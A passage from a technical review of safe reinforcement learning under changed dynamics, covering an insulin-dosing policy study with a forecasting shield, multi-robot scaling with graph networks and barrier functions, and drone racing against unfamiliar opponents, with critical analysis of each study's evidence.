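The same inequality holds for reward, with the largest reward in place of $c_{\max}$. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect cost to change more than reward, but a small rise in cost is enough to break a limit.

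Total variation is also a poor measure for many machines. Suppose a simulated robot always stops after 50 centimetres and the real one after 52. The two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is 9,900, even though the cost can't exceed 100. *SPiDR* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the outcomes are and would be 2 centimetres here. Its central lemma bounds the real cost by the simulated cost plus a term that depends on this distance, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. Two policies with the same simulated cost can therefore have different bounds if one mostly visits states where the simulator is accurate.

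Such bounds work well only if expected future cost changes gradually with the state. A two-centimetre shift in a robot's position hardly matters in the middle of an aisle, but it can make the robot touch a shelf that it would otherwise have stopped just short of.

### One training patient, nine new ones

Diabetes treatment is a good test of changed dynamics because the same dose of insulin affects people differently. Suppose one unit lowers one patient's glucose by 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and another's by 50. If both start at 200, three units would bring the first to a healthy 110 but the second to a dangerously low 50.

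In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how a policy trained on one virtual patient performs on others. Their simulator has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in weight, insulin sensitivity and how quickly they absorb food. The policy can't observe these differences directly. Every five minutes it receives a noisy glucose reading and 13 other numbers, such as the amount of insulin still active and the time until the next meal, and recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate.

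They compared eight safe algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lag, the single-agent relatives of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. They trained separate policies for each age group and for three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without one. Each policy trained on a single patient for five million steps, then treated the nine other patients in the same age group without further training. The experiment used three random seeds.

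The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers also computed a risk index, which rises as glucose becomes dangerously high or low.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
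| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

For seven algorithms, time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. With PPO-Lag, a patient's glucose was out of range for about six hours a day instead of three and a half. PCPO was the exception only because it had never learned to treat its training patient, so its time in range was already low.

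Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of what a safe policy should achieve. On average, the seven working algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new patients.

The choice of algorithm made little difference on new patients. The seven algorithms' results ranged from 82.8% to 89.4% on the training patient, but from 74.1% to 77.7% on new patients. The three that did best in training also dropped the most, apart from a near tie between CPO and CRPO. Some of the algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier and others handle the limit within each policy update, so the multiplier problems seen in robot teams can't be the main cause of the drop.

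### What the comparison isolates

Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven. A note in the appendix indicates that the figures for the training patient also come from seven-day episodes, so the comparison that shows the drop appears to change only the patient. Small errors could build up over the longer episodes and lower both figures, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

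Part of the gap may have nothing to do with transfer, because patient 1 in each group may happen to be easier to treat than the others. A fair test would also train a policy on each of the nine other patients and measure how well it does on that patient. If these policies reached only 80% on average, a transferred policy with 75% would have lost five points to transfer rather than ten. The researchers trained only on patient 1, so we don't know how much of the ten-point gap is due to transfer.

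Training on one patient is also a severe test because the policy is never exposed to differences between patients. Nothing in training rewards it for treating a new patient cautiously until it has data on how they respond. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on real patients are scarce, but a developer with their simulator could train on several virtual patients, which might narrow the gap. Kwon and colleagues call the gap "a structural limitation of training-time constraint enforcement", which is too strong a claim for an experiment that trained no policy on more than one patient.

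The study also doesn't show how much of the loss is specific to safety. All eight algorithms have a cost limit, so there is no policy trained without one for comparison, and time in range measures skill and safety together. The cost is a separate hand-written function that includes terms for rising and falling glucose. The comparison between training and new patients reports clinical measures instead of this cost. Clinical measures matter more to patients, but they don't show how far the policies exceeded their training limit.

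These weaknesses cast more doubt on the explanation for the drop than on the drop itself. Seven algorithms had similar drops, and each resulting policy would have looked safe if tested only on the patient it was trained on.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues tested a fix that leaves the policy unchanged and adds a shield to predict the effect of each dose. The shield adjusts its model to the patient while it runs, unlike a shield computed in advance from a fixed model.

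The predictor first turns a patient's recent history into several forecasts, each from a different learned pattern of glucose change. It then compares such forecasts with what actually happened to this patient earlier and finds the weights that fit best:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \|Gw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

Here $G$ holds the forecasts, $y$ the observed changes in glucose, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on extreme weights. For example, if one pattern resembles fast absorption and another slow absorption, a patient who absorbs food quickly gets a larger weight on the first. The weights come from a single calculation, so the networks need no further training.

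At each decision, the shield's response depends on the current glucose level. Below 60 mg/dL, it favours a rescue snack and discourages all insulin. At 80 or above, it pairs the policy's highest-rated doses with every available amount of food and predicts glucose for each combination. It penalises combinations whose predicted level falls below 80 or rises too high.

The shield does not use forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors repeatedly triggered unnecessary snacks. Forecasting therefore stops just above the danger zone, and the patient relies on the original policy in that range. The simulator still blocks all insulin below 70.

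Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the forecast. If it predicts at least 80 mg/dL throughout, the true level then stays at or above 70 mg/dL with the same probability. This safety guarantee holds only if the predictor is that accurate for this patient.

For several groups, the predictor is not accurate enough for that margin. In the researchers' main accuracy test, its typical error was 4.4 mg/dL, and they chose a margin of about twice that. But in a separate test on unseen data, its mean absolute error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, and exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups. Adjusting the weights to each patient reduced these errors by only 1% to 10%, so most of the forecast's accuracy came from what the predictor had learned in advance.

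The guarantee also covers one forecast at a time. A week contains 84 two-hour periods. If each had an independent 1% chance of failure, a patient would have a 57% chance of at least one failure in the week.

The shield makes risky actions less likely but does not strictly forbid them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from a risky action's score before the scores are converted to probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 lowers the chance of the risky dose to almost 6%, and a penalty of 15 lowers it to about three in a million. The researchers chose the penalty for each algorithm using separate validation data.

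In their tests, the shield usually helped:

| Algorithm | Gain in time in range, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump | Change in variability, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
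| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The largest gain was 14 percentage points, for PPO-Lag on type 2 diabetes with a pump. In the same group, CPO reached a time in range of 95%. CUP gained nothing on type 1 diabetes, and PCPO stayed below 46% in every group. The shield chooses mainly among doses that the policy already favours, so it helps little when the policy rarely proposes a good dose.

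Without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly. Their figures fit this explanation. With PPO-Lag, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 17% to 9%, while the rate of high-glucose events rose only from 0.3% to 1.8%. The reduction in low-glucose events was probably worth the added variability in that case, though doctors also consider swings in glucose harmful in themselves.

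A simpler shield with fixed rules did worse than no shield in most cases. With PPO-Lag on type 1 diabetes, it cut low-glucose events from 13% to 3% but raised high-glucose events from 2% to 14%. When glucose was high, the shield forced an insulin dose that pushed glucose too low. Its rule for low glucose then forced a snack that pushed glucose up again.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from forecasting, because the predictive shield also contains a fixed rule against large doses while glucose is between 70 and 180, and the researchers didn't test that rule alone. They describe the predictor's training data by age group but don't say which patients supplied it. If the test patients were among them, the shield had information that the policies lacked.

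The size of the gains is also uncertain. In the main results, the gains averaged 7.8 points for CPO and 8.9 for PPO-Lag over the three conditions. In a later test, under the same assumption that patients followed every recommendation, the gains were 3.5 and 5.6 points. That test used a slightly different set of penalties, which may explain part of the difference. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the gains from the shield were still 1.9 to 5.0 points.

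The predictive shield also slows the program. An evaluation with PPO-Lag took 434 seconds with the shield and 11 without it. This matters little when the program has five minutes for each decision, but a robot that must react within a tenth of a second would need a much faster version. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and they haven't tested the shield on real patients.

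### Many network layouts at once

With several agents, a policy can fail in a new environment because it never learned about similar environments, or because it trained on so many that it learned none of them well. The diabetes policies each trained on one patient, so they can only show the first kind of failure. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes for vehicles that share radio channels.

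In their benchmark, 4, 8 or 16 agents each send a message from one vehicle to another on a simulated motorway. Every millisecond, each agent chooses one of four channels and a transmission power. More power speeds up the agent's own message but interferes with others on the same channel. A new layout of vehicles changes the dynamics because it changes how strong the interference is, so the same joint action can deliver a message quickly in one layout and hardly at all in another.

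Wang and colleagues scored eight algorithms on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 1, for a strong search-based solution. Most algorithms scored close to 1 when trained and tested on a single layout. The researchers then trained them on 15,000 layouts for 4 agents, or 60,000 for the larger teams, and tested them on nine others. Average scores fell by 23 percentage points with 4 agents, 40 with 8 and 59 with 16. Going from 4 to 16 agents on a single layout lowered scores by only 7 points.

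To find the cause, Wang and colleagues added the nine test layouts to the training data for 16 agents. The score of IDQN, in which each agent learns separately with DQN, rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. The score of IPPO, which does the same with PPO, rose from 0.58 to 0.59. On single layouts, IDQN had scored 0.84 and IPPO 0.99. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is learning one policy for many layouts, rather than coping with unseen ones.

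This test is weak because the added layouts could hardly have changed the result. IDQN trained for 30,000 episodes and IPPO for 100,000. If each episode used one layout drawn at random from about 60,000, each added layout came up an average of 0.5 times for IDQN and fewer than two times for IPPO. Comparing scores on the nine test layouts with scores on the other training layouts would have been more informative.

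Another of their results supports the same conclusion better. When each agent received only local information instead of the state of the whole network, IPPO's score with 16 agents rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and IDQN's from 0.09 to 0.57. The test layouts were as new to the agents as before, so novelty alone can't explain the low scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full state, about 20 times larger with 16 agents, made it harder for the neural networks to identify the relevant information. But a smaller input may also help a policy generalise, so this result doesn't fully separate the two causes.

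The two problems need different fixes. A policy trained on too few layouts needs more of them, but one that fails to learn from 60,000 needs a better way to represent them or to adapt while it runs.

The benchmark measures reward, not safety. The messages would help real cars avoid collisions, but the agents have no cost limit. Their score combines data rates with a bonus for finishing a message and doesn't show how often messages were late. A drop of 59 points therefore can't be converted into a violation rate, and a policy trained under a cost limit might lose more or less than that.

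### From the simulator to hardware

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot also changes the dynamics, and here nobody knows the new dynamics exactly. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator, for example with different masses and amounts of friction, in the hope that the real robot resembles one of them.

*SPiDR* extends this to CMDPs by applying the cost limit to the average over all versions, and points out that meeting this limit doesn't guarantee safety on the real system. Suppose a robot trains on ten simulated floors and has an expected cost of 0.05 on nine of them and 0.5 on the slipperiest. The average is 0.095, within a limit of 0.1. If the real floor is like the slipperiest one, the robot's expected cost will be five times the limit, even though it trained on that floor.

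A stricter method, based on the Wasserstein lemma, is to train the policy so that the whole upper bound, including the mismatch term, stays under the limit. The real robot will then stay within the limit too. The mismatch term provides a margin for error, but engineers need a reliable estimate of it for a robot whose dynamics they don't fully know. A high estimate could make the robot too cautious to be useful, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

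Policies trained in a simulator can work on real machines, as they did for the humanoid and the drone of Mestres and colleagues and for the Def-MARL drones. But a successful trial tests the policy only on the machine as it was that day, so it doesn't show how much wear or extra load the policy can tolerate.

A few sets of Def-MARL flights with one type of drone can't show how a team's safety declines as the dynamics move further from the simulator's. Engineers could measure this by running a fixed team policy while gradually weakening the brakes, first on one robot and then on all of them. In the trials with one weakened robot, collisions among the other robots would show how far the effects of its fault spread through the team.

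## More agents and unfamiliar partners

A company gives its robots a new problem when it adds robots to the team or replaces some of the robots that the others learned to work with, even if the floor, the brakes and the cost limit stay the same. Researchers have largely solved the technical difficulty of feeding another robot's data into a trained network. Keeping the robots safe in a denser crowd, or beside partners that behave differently, is harder.

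### Making room for another robot

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and multiplies them by a table of weights, with one column for each input. Suppose each of three robots observes four numbers about every other robot, two for its relative position and two for its relative velocity. The network then has eight columns for the two partners. A fourth robot adds four more numbers, but the table has no weights for them. A central network that outputs an acceleration for each of three robots also has no output for the fourth.

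If a designer reserves spare columns for future robots and fills them with zeros, the weights that multiply those zeros don't change during training. When a new robot is added, its position is multiplied by weights that still have their random starting values. The network may also choose a different action if two partners swap columns, even though nothing in the hall has changed.

A graph neural network avoids both problems. It represents robots and obstacles as nodes and draws an edge to each robot from everything that robot can sense. The same small network processes every edge and turns the relative position and velocity of neighbour $j$ into a message $m_{ij}$ for robot $i$. A step called attention then combines the messages:

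$$q_i=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,m_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Another small network computes the score $s_{ij}$, which measures how much neighbour $j$ matters. The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The result $q_i$ has the same length for two neighbours as for twenty, and it does not depend on their order. A final network turns $q_i$ into an action. If all robots share one policy, a new robot only needs a copy of it.

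However, a network that accepts more neighbours may still handle them badly. Suppose a robot has one neighbour on a collision course, with a score of 2, and one harmless neighbour, with a score of 0. The dangerous neighbour gets 88% of the weight. With twelve harmless neighbours instead of one, it gets only 38%, although it is as close as before. Training could teach the network to give dangerous neighbours much higher scores, but training with only two or three neighbours at a time does little to encourage this.

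### From three robots to 96

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) introduced SS-MARL, which combines a graph network with constrained policy updates like those of MACPO. Robots sense and communicate within a fixed radius, and several rounds of messages carry information from robots further away. The critics, which estimate future reward and cost during training, use attention to combine information about all the robots into one vector of fixed length.

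The simulated robots had to reach their own goals without colliding. The cost limit allowed each robot one collision per 100-step episode. Du and colleagues first trained new policies for teams of three, six and nine robots, which tests reuse of the algorithm. They compared SS-MARL with a version of MACPO with memory and fixed-size inputs, and with InforMARL, a graph-based method that uses reward penalties instead of a cost limit.

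| Retrained at each team size | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, runs in which every robot arrived | 100% | 93% | 3% |
| SS-MARL, collisions per robot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| InforMARL, runs in which every robot arrived | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| InforMARL, collisions per robot | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| MACPO, runs in which every robot arrived | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| MACPO, collisions per robot | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

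The collision figures are the published costs divided by the number of robots. Those costs appear to be team totals, because Du and colleagues describe a cost of 7.00 for nine robots as within the limit. On this reading, SS-MARL stayed within the limit at every size, while MACPO exceeded it by a factor of 2.6 with three robots and 4.2 with nine. MACPO had access to global information, so a lack of information doesn't explain its result. But Du and colleagues developed SS-MARL and ran the comparison themselves, so they may have tuned their own method more carefully.

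They then ran the policy trained with three robots on larger teams without further training. With 96 robots, every robot arrived in more than 90% of runs, and each had fewer than five collisions on average. The area grew in proportion to the team, so the density stayed the same.

A policy trained with three robots did better when run with 96 than a policy trained with nine did when run with nine. Time is probably part of the reason, since the zero-shot runs lasted 200 steps instead of 100 and robots in larger teams had further to travel. Training nine robots together is also harder than training three. An engineer with a large team of robots may therefore get better results by training a small team and copying its policy to every robot than by training the whole team together.

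The evidence on safety is weaker. A limit of one collision in 100 steps allows two in 200, so an average of just under five in 200 steps would be almost two and a half times the limit. A run also counts as successful if every robot arrives, even if some collide on the way. A successful run with 96 robots could therefore include more than 400 collisions, counted robot by robot.

Du and colleagues ran one hardware task with three miniature vehicles and one with six, and reported no collisions. These runs are too few to estimate a collision rate, and all the evidence for large teams comes from simulation.

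### Crowding matters more than team size

The SS-MARL tests kept the density constant, but warehouses usually add robots without adding floor space. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) separated the effects of team size and crowding. They introduced the graph control barrier function (GCBF), which each robot computes from its neighbours, and learned it together with a policy for 16 simulated vehicles.

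When they added robots without enlarging the area, the robots became more crowded, and the success rate (the share of robots that reach their goals without ever colliding) fell for both kinds of car. It also fell when they enlarged the area to keep the density constant, because the robots had longer journeys and met more of the others on the way. When they kept the density constant and capped each journey at four units of distance, the success rate never fell below 97.1%. Adding robots therefore lowered the success rate only slightly unless each robot also met more of the others.

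A robot is more likely to collide at least once as it has more encounters, even if its policy handles each one equally well. If it has a 0.1% chance of colliding in each encounter, it has a 99% chance of staying safe through ten encounters but only an 82% chance through 200. In a denser hall, it may also face situations that never arose in training, such as five robots converging on one spot, and then the risk per encounter rises too.

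The 2023 method could also adjust its policy during the tests, using a few steps of further optimisation whenever an action violated the learned barrier condition. Its results are therefore not strictly zero-shot. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) removed this step because it required robots to exchange their intended actions. Its policy stays fixed after training with eight robots and eight obstacles, so its tests on larger teams are zero-shot.

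| Test of a trained policy | Robots in training | Most robots in test | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, zero-shot | 3 | 96 | same as in training | fewer than 5 collisions per robot in 200 steps |
| GCBF, policy adjusted during test | 16 | more than 1,000 | rises with team size | more than 50% safe and at their goals |
| GCBF+, zero-shot | 8 | 1,024 | 8 to 32 times that in training | more than 80% safe |
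| GCBF+ with obstacles, zero-shot | 8 | 1,024 | 0.6 to 2 times that in training | more than 98% safe and at their goals |

In the main GCBF+ test, the robots were 8 to 32 times as densely packed in the largest team as in training, depending on the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in density as more than a hundredfold, but they compare the largest test team with the smallest, which had more space than the robots had in training. In the most crowded two-dimensional test, a robot would have about 12 others within sensing range if they were spread evenly, compared with an average of about one-third in training.

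A safety rate of 80% means that about 200 of 1,024 robots collide at some point in a run of 4,096 steps. The alternatives did far worse in the harder environments, but this rate is still too low for any warehouse.

The tests with obstacles used larger areas, where the robots were at most twice as dense as in training and the obstacles were no denser. The much better results in these tests fit the 2023 finding that crowding does more harm than team size. But the vehicles had simple, linear dynamics, which were easier for every method, so crowding doesn't explain the whole difference.

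As the number of robots grew, fewer GCBF+ robots reached their goals, probably because they deadlocked more often. Nearly all InforMARL robots reached their goals, but many more of them collided. Comparing the methods only by how many robots arrived would therefore favor InforMARL, the more dangerous one.

### A proof for teams of any size

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a single graph barrier function can keep a team of any size safe. The proof relies on a limit to how many neighbours a robot can have. Their robots have a radius of 0.05 and sense others within 0.5. On a flat floor, at most 120 other robots can fit within that range without touching, however large the team is. If the barrier function is valid for every possible neighbourhood, it remains valid as the team grows.

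The function must also change smoothly when a neighbour enters or leaves sensing range. Otherwise, a robot's classification could jump from safe to unsafe just because another robot had come into range. The attention weights keep the function smooth. In the experiments, a neighbour's weight shrank towards zero as the neighbour approached the edge of the range, although the training objective did not explicitly require this.

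The theorem assumes that the barrier function is valid, but training doesn't establish that. In training with eight robots, no robot has more than seven neighbours, so the network has to extrapolate to more crowded neighbourhoods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying that the learned networks always keep the robots safe is difficult, if not impossible. The proof therefore explains why a barrier function can work for larger teams, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned one does.

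The hardware tests used at most eight drones, the same number as in training, so they don't show whether the policy stays safe with more. Six drones swapped places 32 times without a collision. This is a good result for a policy trained in simulation, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 9% per trial.

### Partners as part of the dynamics

A team can also become less safe when its size and density stay the same, because each robot's partners are part of its dynamics. If $P$ gives the next state for a joint action and each partner $j$ follows a policy $\pi_j$, then robot $i$ in effect faces the dynamics

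$$P_i(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a^j\mid s),$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the partners' actions. When the company updates the software on one robot, $P$ stays the same, but $P_i$ changes for every other robot in the hall.

The bound on changes in cost from the single-robot case therefore applies here too. Take a team of eight in which the action distributions of a robot's seven partners each shift by at most 0.001 in total variation. The shifts add up, as they do when several robots slip, to at most 0.007. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost of 1 per step, the robot's expected cost can change by at most

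$$\frac{0.99\times 0.007}{(1-0.99)^2}=69.3,$$

compared with 9.9 if only one partner changes. With eleven such partners, the bound would exceed the highest possible cost and no longer rule out anything.

This is a worst case, since most partners are too far away to matter at any given moment, and a change can also make things safer, for example if the partners brake earlier. But an unfamiliar partner may differ from the old one by much more than 0.001. When a robot that passes on the left replaces one that passed on the right, the partner's action distribution shifts by almost 1 when both robots have to choose a side.

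GCBF+ depends on every robot following the policy used in training. If they all do, Zhang and colleagues explain, a robot can meet its safety condition without knowing what the others are about to do. For comparison, the researchers tested a planner that assumed every neighbour would keep moving at its current velocity. Its success rate fell sharply as the team grew, largely because the neighbours changed velocity.

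Hand-made barrier filters can have a similar weakness. In one decentralised version that Zhang and colleagues tested, two robots share equal responsibility for avoiding each other. If they need to reduce their closing speed by 1 metre per second, each contributes half. If the second robot comes from another manufacturer and contributes nothing, the pair achieves only half the reduction it needs, even though the first robot's filter has worked as designed.

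The first robot could instead treat the stranger as an obstacle and make the whole correction itself. This is safer, but it slows the robot down, and it may not be enough if the stranger drives straight at it. GCBF+ distinguishes robots from obstacles by labelling them as different kinds of node. In one hardware demonstration, a person moved a drone-sized obstacle unpredictably among the drones, and the drones avoided it. The demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate, and the drones didn't have to work out whether the object would cooperate.

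### Drone races against unfamiliar opponents

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) tested drones against unfamiliar opponents on a much larger scale. The drones fly three laps through seven gates and earn reward for progress and rank. Penalties discourage collisions and flying too close to each other, but there is no cost limit. An attention network processes the opponents' positions and velocities, so one policy can race any number of them.

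Most of the policies trained in simulated four-drone races, and the kind of opponent depended on the training method. Single-agent policies trained alone and couldn't observe opponents. In independent training, four drones learned at the same time, each with its own network. In self-play, a drone raced against earlier versions of itself. In league training, a drone raced against a mix of its earlier versions and 20 fixed opponents: four single-agent policies and 16 snapshots from independent training.

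The independently trained drones overfitted to the three opponents they had trained with. They almost never collided with those opponents, because the four had settled on compatible racing lines. When Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average.

Racing against copies is an unusually hard test of this kind because the drones all head for the same line, while an unfamiliar opponent might take a different one. But the independent policies were also fragile against other opponents, in a broader simulated test of more than 64,000 four-drone races with opponents from all the training regimes.

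The researchers also raised the number of drones from one to eight in simulation, again with copies of one policy. League-trained drones completed on average about 90% of the race with four drones, the number used in training, and 56% with eight. A drone that crashes halfway counts as completing 50%, so at least 44% of the drones, and probably more, failed to finish the eight-drone races. Averaged over all race sizes, the crash rate was 23.30% for league training and 77.99% for single-agent training.

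Eight drones heading for the same gate are also more crowded than four, so the fall to 56% combines the effects of more drones and higher density, as in the GCBF+ tests in a fixed area. It doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar opponents, because every drone in those races flew the same policy.

The real races had at most four drones. League-trained policies completed every race with two or three drones and averaged 90.87% completion with four. The four-drone average comes from 12 individual flights, apparently in only three races. All the policies moved from simulation to hardware without further training.

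Some of the real races included a human pilot, Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. The league policy completed all five of its one-on-one races against him, and when three drones with the same policy raced him, they completed an average of 91.67%. He completed 53.33% in the one-on-one races and 58.33% in the others. No human pilot had taken part in training, so these races are the best hardware evidence that the policy can cope with an unfamiliar opponent. However, he was usually behind and took risks to catch up, so the drones seldom had to react to him. He and a drone made contact once, in a one-on-one race.

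### How much variety in training helps

One way to handle unfamiliar partners is to train with many different ones. A policy trained with cautious, aggressive and clumsy partners can't rely on the habits of any one of them. This is a form of domain randomisation that varies the partners instead of physical properties such as friction and mass.

The difference between the crash rates of 23.30% and 77.99% is poor evidence for this answer, because the single-agent policies couldn't see their opponents. Four copies of such a policy had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate, since they all chose the same line. The comparison shows that drones need to observe and practise with others, but not that those others have to be varied.

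The comparison between league training and self-play is fairer because both kinds of policy could see their opponents. Both completed about 90% of the race against three copies of themselves, but the league policies performed better with more than four drones. In the mixed four-drone races, self-play policies completed about 80%, and league policies completed more than any other kind. The league policies were also slightly faster, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 5.06 for self-play. The extra variety in league training therefore made the drones safer without slowing them down.

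But the opponents in the mixed races came from the same few training regimes, two of which had supplied the fixed opponents in league training. Most of the strategies were new examples of familiar kinds, although Geles and colleagues describe some as new to the policy. A stronger test would leave one kind of opponent out of training, such as all the single-agent racers, and then measure how often the league policy collides with them.

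The training partners must also include dangerous ones. Even then, as with randomised floors, a policy can meet a cost limit on average across its training partners and still far exceed it with the reckless ones. A separate limit for each kind of partner would prevent this, but the designer would need to know the kinds in advance.

Geles and colleagues suggest that robots will learn to coexist safely through demanding interaction rather than through "isolated safety constraints". Their experiments can't establish this because the researchers didn't train any policy under a cost limit. Giving the proximity penalty more weight also made the drones safer but slower, and the researchers chose a weight at which the drones completed just over 89% of simulated four-drone races. Designers who move the method to a warehouse would have to choose that weight again.

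### Learning about a new partner without hitting it

A robot could also adapt to a new partner after meeting it. The racing policy has a memory of recent observations, so it may be able to adjust to an opponent's habits during a race without changing its weights. Geles and colleagues don't compare it with a policy without memory, so it isn't clear how much memory contributes. It is of little use at the first gate, where many of the collisions between single-agent policies happened, because the drones have hardly seen each other fly by then.

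Fine-tuning with the new partner would mean learning partly from collisions. A more cautious approach is to treat every newcomer as an uncooperative obstacle at first, keep a wide margin around it, and narrow the margin as evidence accumulates, but this can take a long time. To be 95% confident that a newcomer breaks the passing rule in fewer than 1% of encounters, a robot would need to see it follow the rule about 300 times in a row. A software update to the newcomer could make that evidence obsolete.

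The adjustment step in the 2023 GCBF method comes closest to safe adaptation in these experiments, because it changes a robot's policy when the barrier function indicates a violation, before any collision. But the step requires the neighbours' planned actions, and the barrier function was trained only with neighbours that all ran the same policy. A robot from another manufacturer may not transmit its planned actions, and the function's estimate of how much room that robot needs may be wrong.

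## Why safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than task skill

Suppose the robots have the same brakes and partners but now have to restock shelves instead of delivering to the packing station. If they then collide more often, the company can't tell whether they have become less safe in particular or less skilled in general. The diabetes study left the same question open because every policy in it had a cost limit.

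In May 2026, a group of researchers compared agents that learned from a safe teacher with agents that learned from an unsafe one. Both copied their teachers about equally well on tasks from training, but on new tasks the agents with a safe teacher copied it much less accurately than the other agents copied theirs. The researchers argue that weak training methods only partly explain this difference, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the unsafe way does.

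### How sharply behaviour depends on the task

For example, a robot might start at a door and drive to one of ten shelves along the opposite wall. A robot that ignores safety drives in a straight line, so its heading changes by a few degrees from one shelf to the next. If there is a pillar in the middle of the hall, a safe robot passes to the left of it on the way to shelves 1 to 5 and to the right on the way to shelves 6 to 10.

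Suppose a robot has learned the routes to shelves 5 and 7 and has to work out the route to shelf 6. If nothing is in the way, it can average the two headings and arrive at roughly the right place. But if one learned route passes a pillar on the left and the other passes it on the right, averaging them steers the robot into the pillar.

The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity. If $f(\theta)$ is the right behaviour for task $\theta$, the constant is the largest ratio between a change in behaviour and the change in the task that caused it:

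$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{\theta_1\ne\theta_2}\frac{\|f(\theta_1)-f(\theta_2)\|}{\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|}.$$

An agent that copies the behaviour for the most similar training task, at a distance $\delta$, makes an error of at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\delta$. If the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ doubles, the training tasks must be twice as close together to give the same error bound. This requires twice as many training tasks if each is described by one number, and about a thousand times as many if each is described by ten. Since this is only an upper bound, a large constant allows large errors but doesn't make them certain.

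The researchers distinguish two kinds of safety. Risk avoidance means staying out of a set of banned states, such as the space the pillar occupies. Risk handling means doing the task as well as possible under the worst disturbance from a given set, such as the worst gust of wind up to a certain strength. Their experiments cover both, but their theorem covers only risk handling.

### A model in which the best controller is known

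The theorem concerns linear-quadratic control, a standard model in which the state changes by

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the system's deviation from where it should be, $u_t$ is the agent's correction, and $w_t$ is a disturbance. The norm $\|A\|$ is the largest fraction of a deviation that can remain after one step without correction. It is below 1, so deviations fade even if the agent does nothing.

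The penalty at each step is $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, where $Q$ weights the deviations and $R$ weights the effort. In the model, tasks differ only in $Q$. For example, a robot that carries glass might have a large weight on sideways deviations, and a robot that carries pillows a small one.

For every task there is a best linear controller, $u_t=K(Q)x_t$. The unsafe controller, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, minimises the expected total cost when disturbances average zero. This is the linear-quadratic regulator found in textbooks. The safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, minimises the highest cost per unit of disturbance energy,

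$$\sup_{w}\ \frac{\sum_t \big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)}{\sum_t\|w_t\|^2},$$

which engineers call $H_\infty$ control. The unsafe controller here is not reckless. It just makes no provision for a disturbance that keeps pushing in the most harmful direction.

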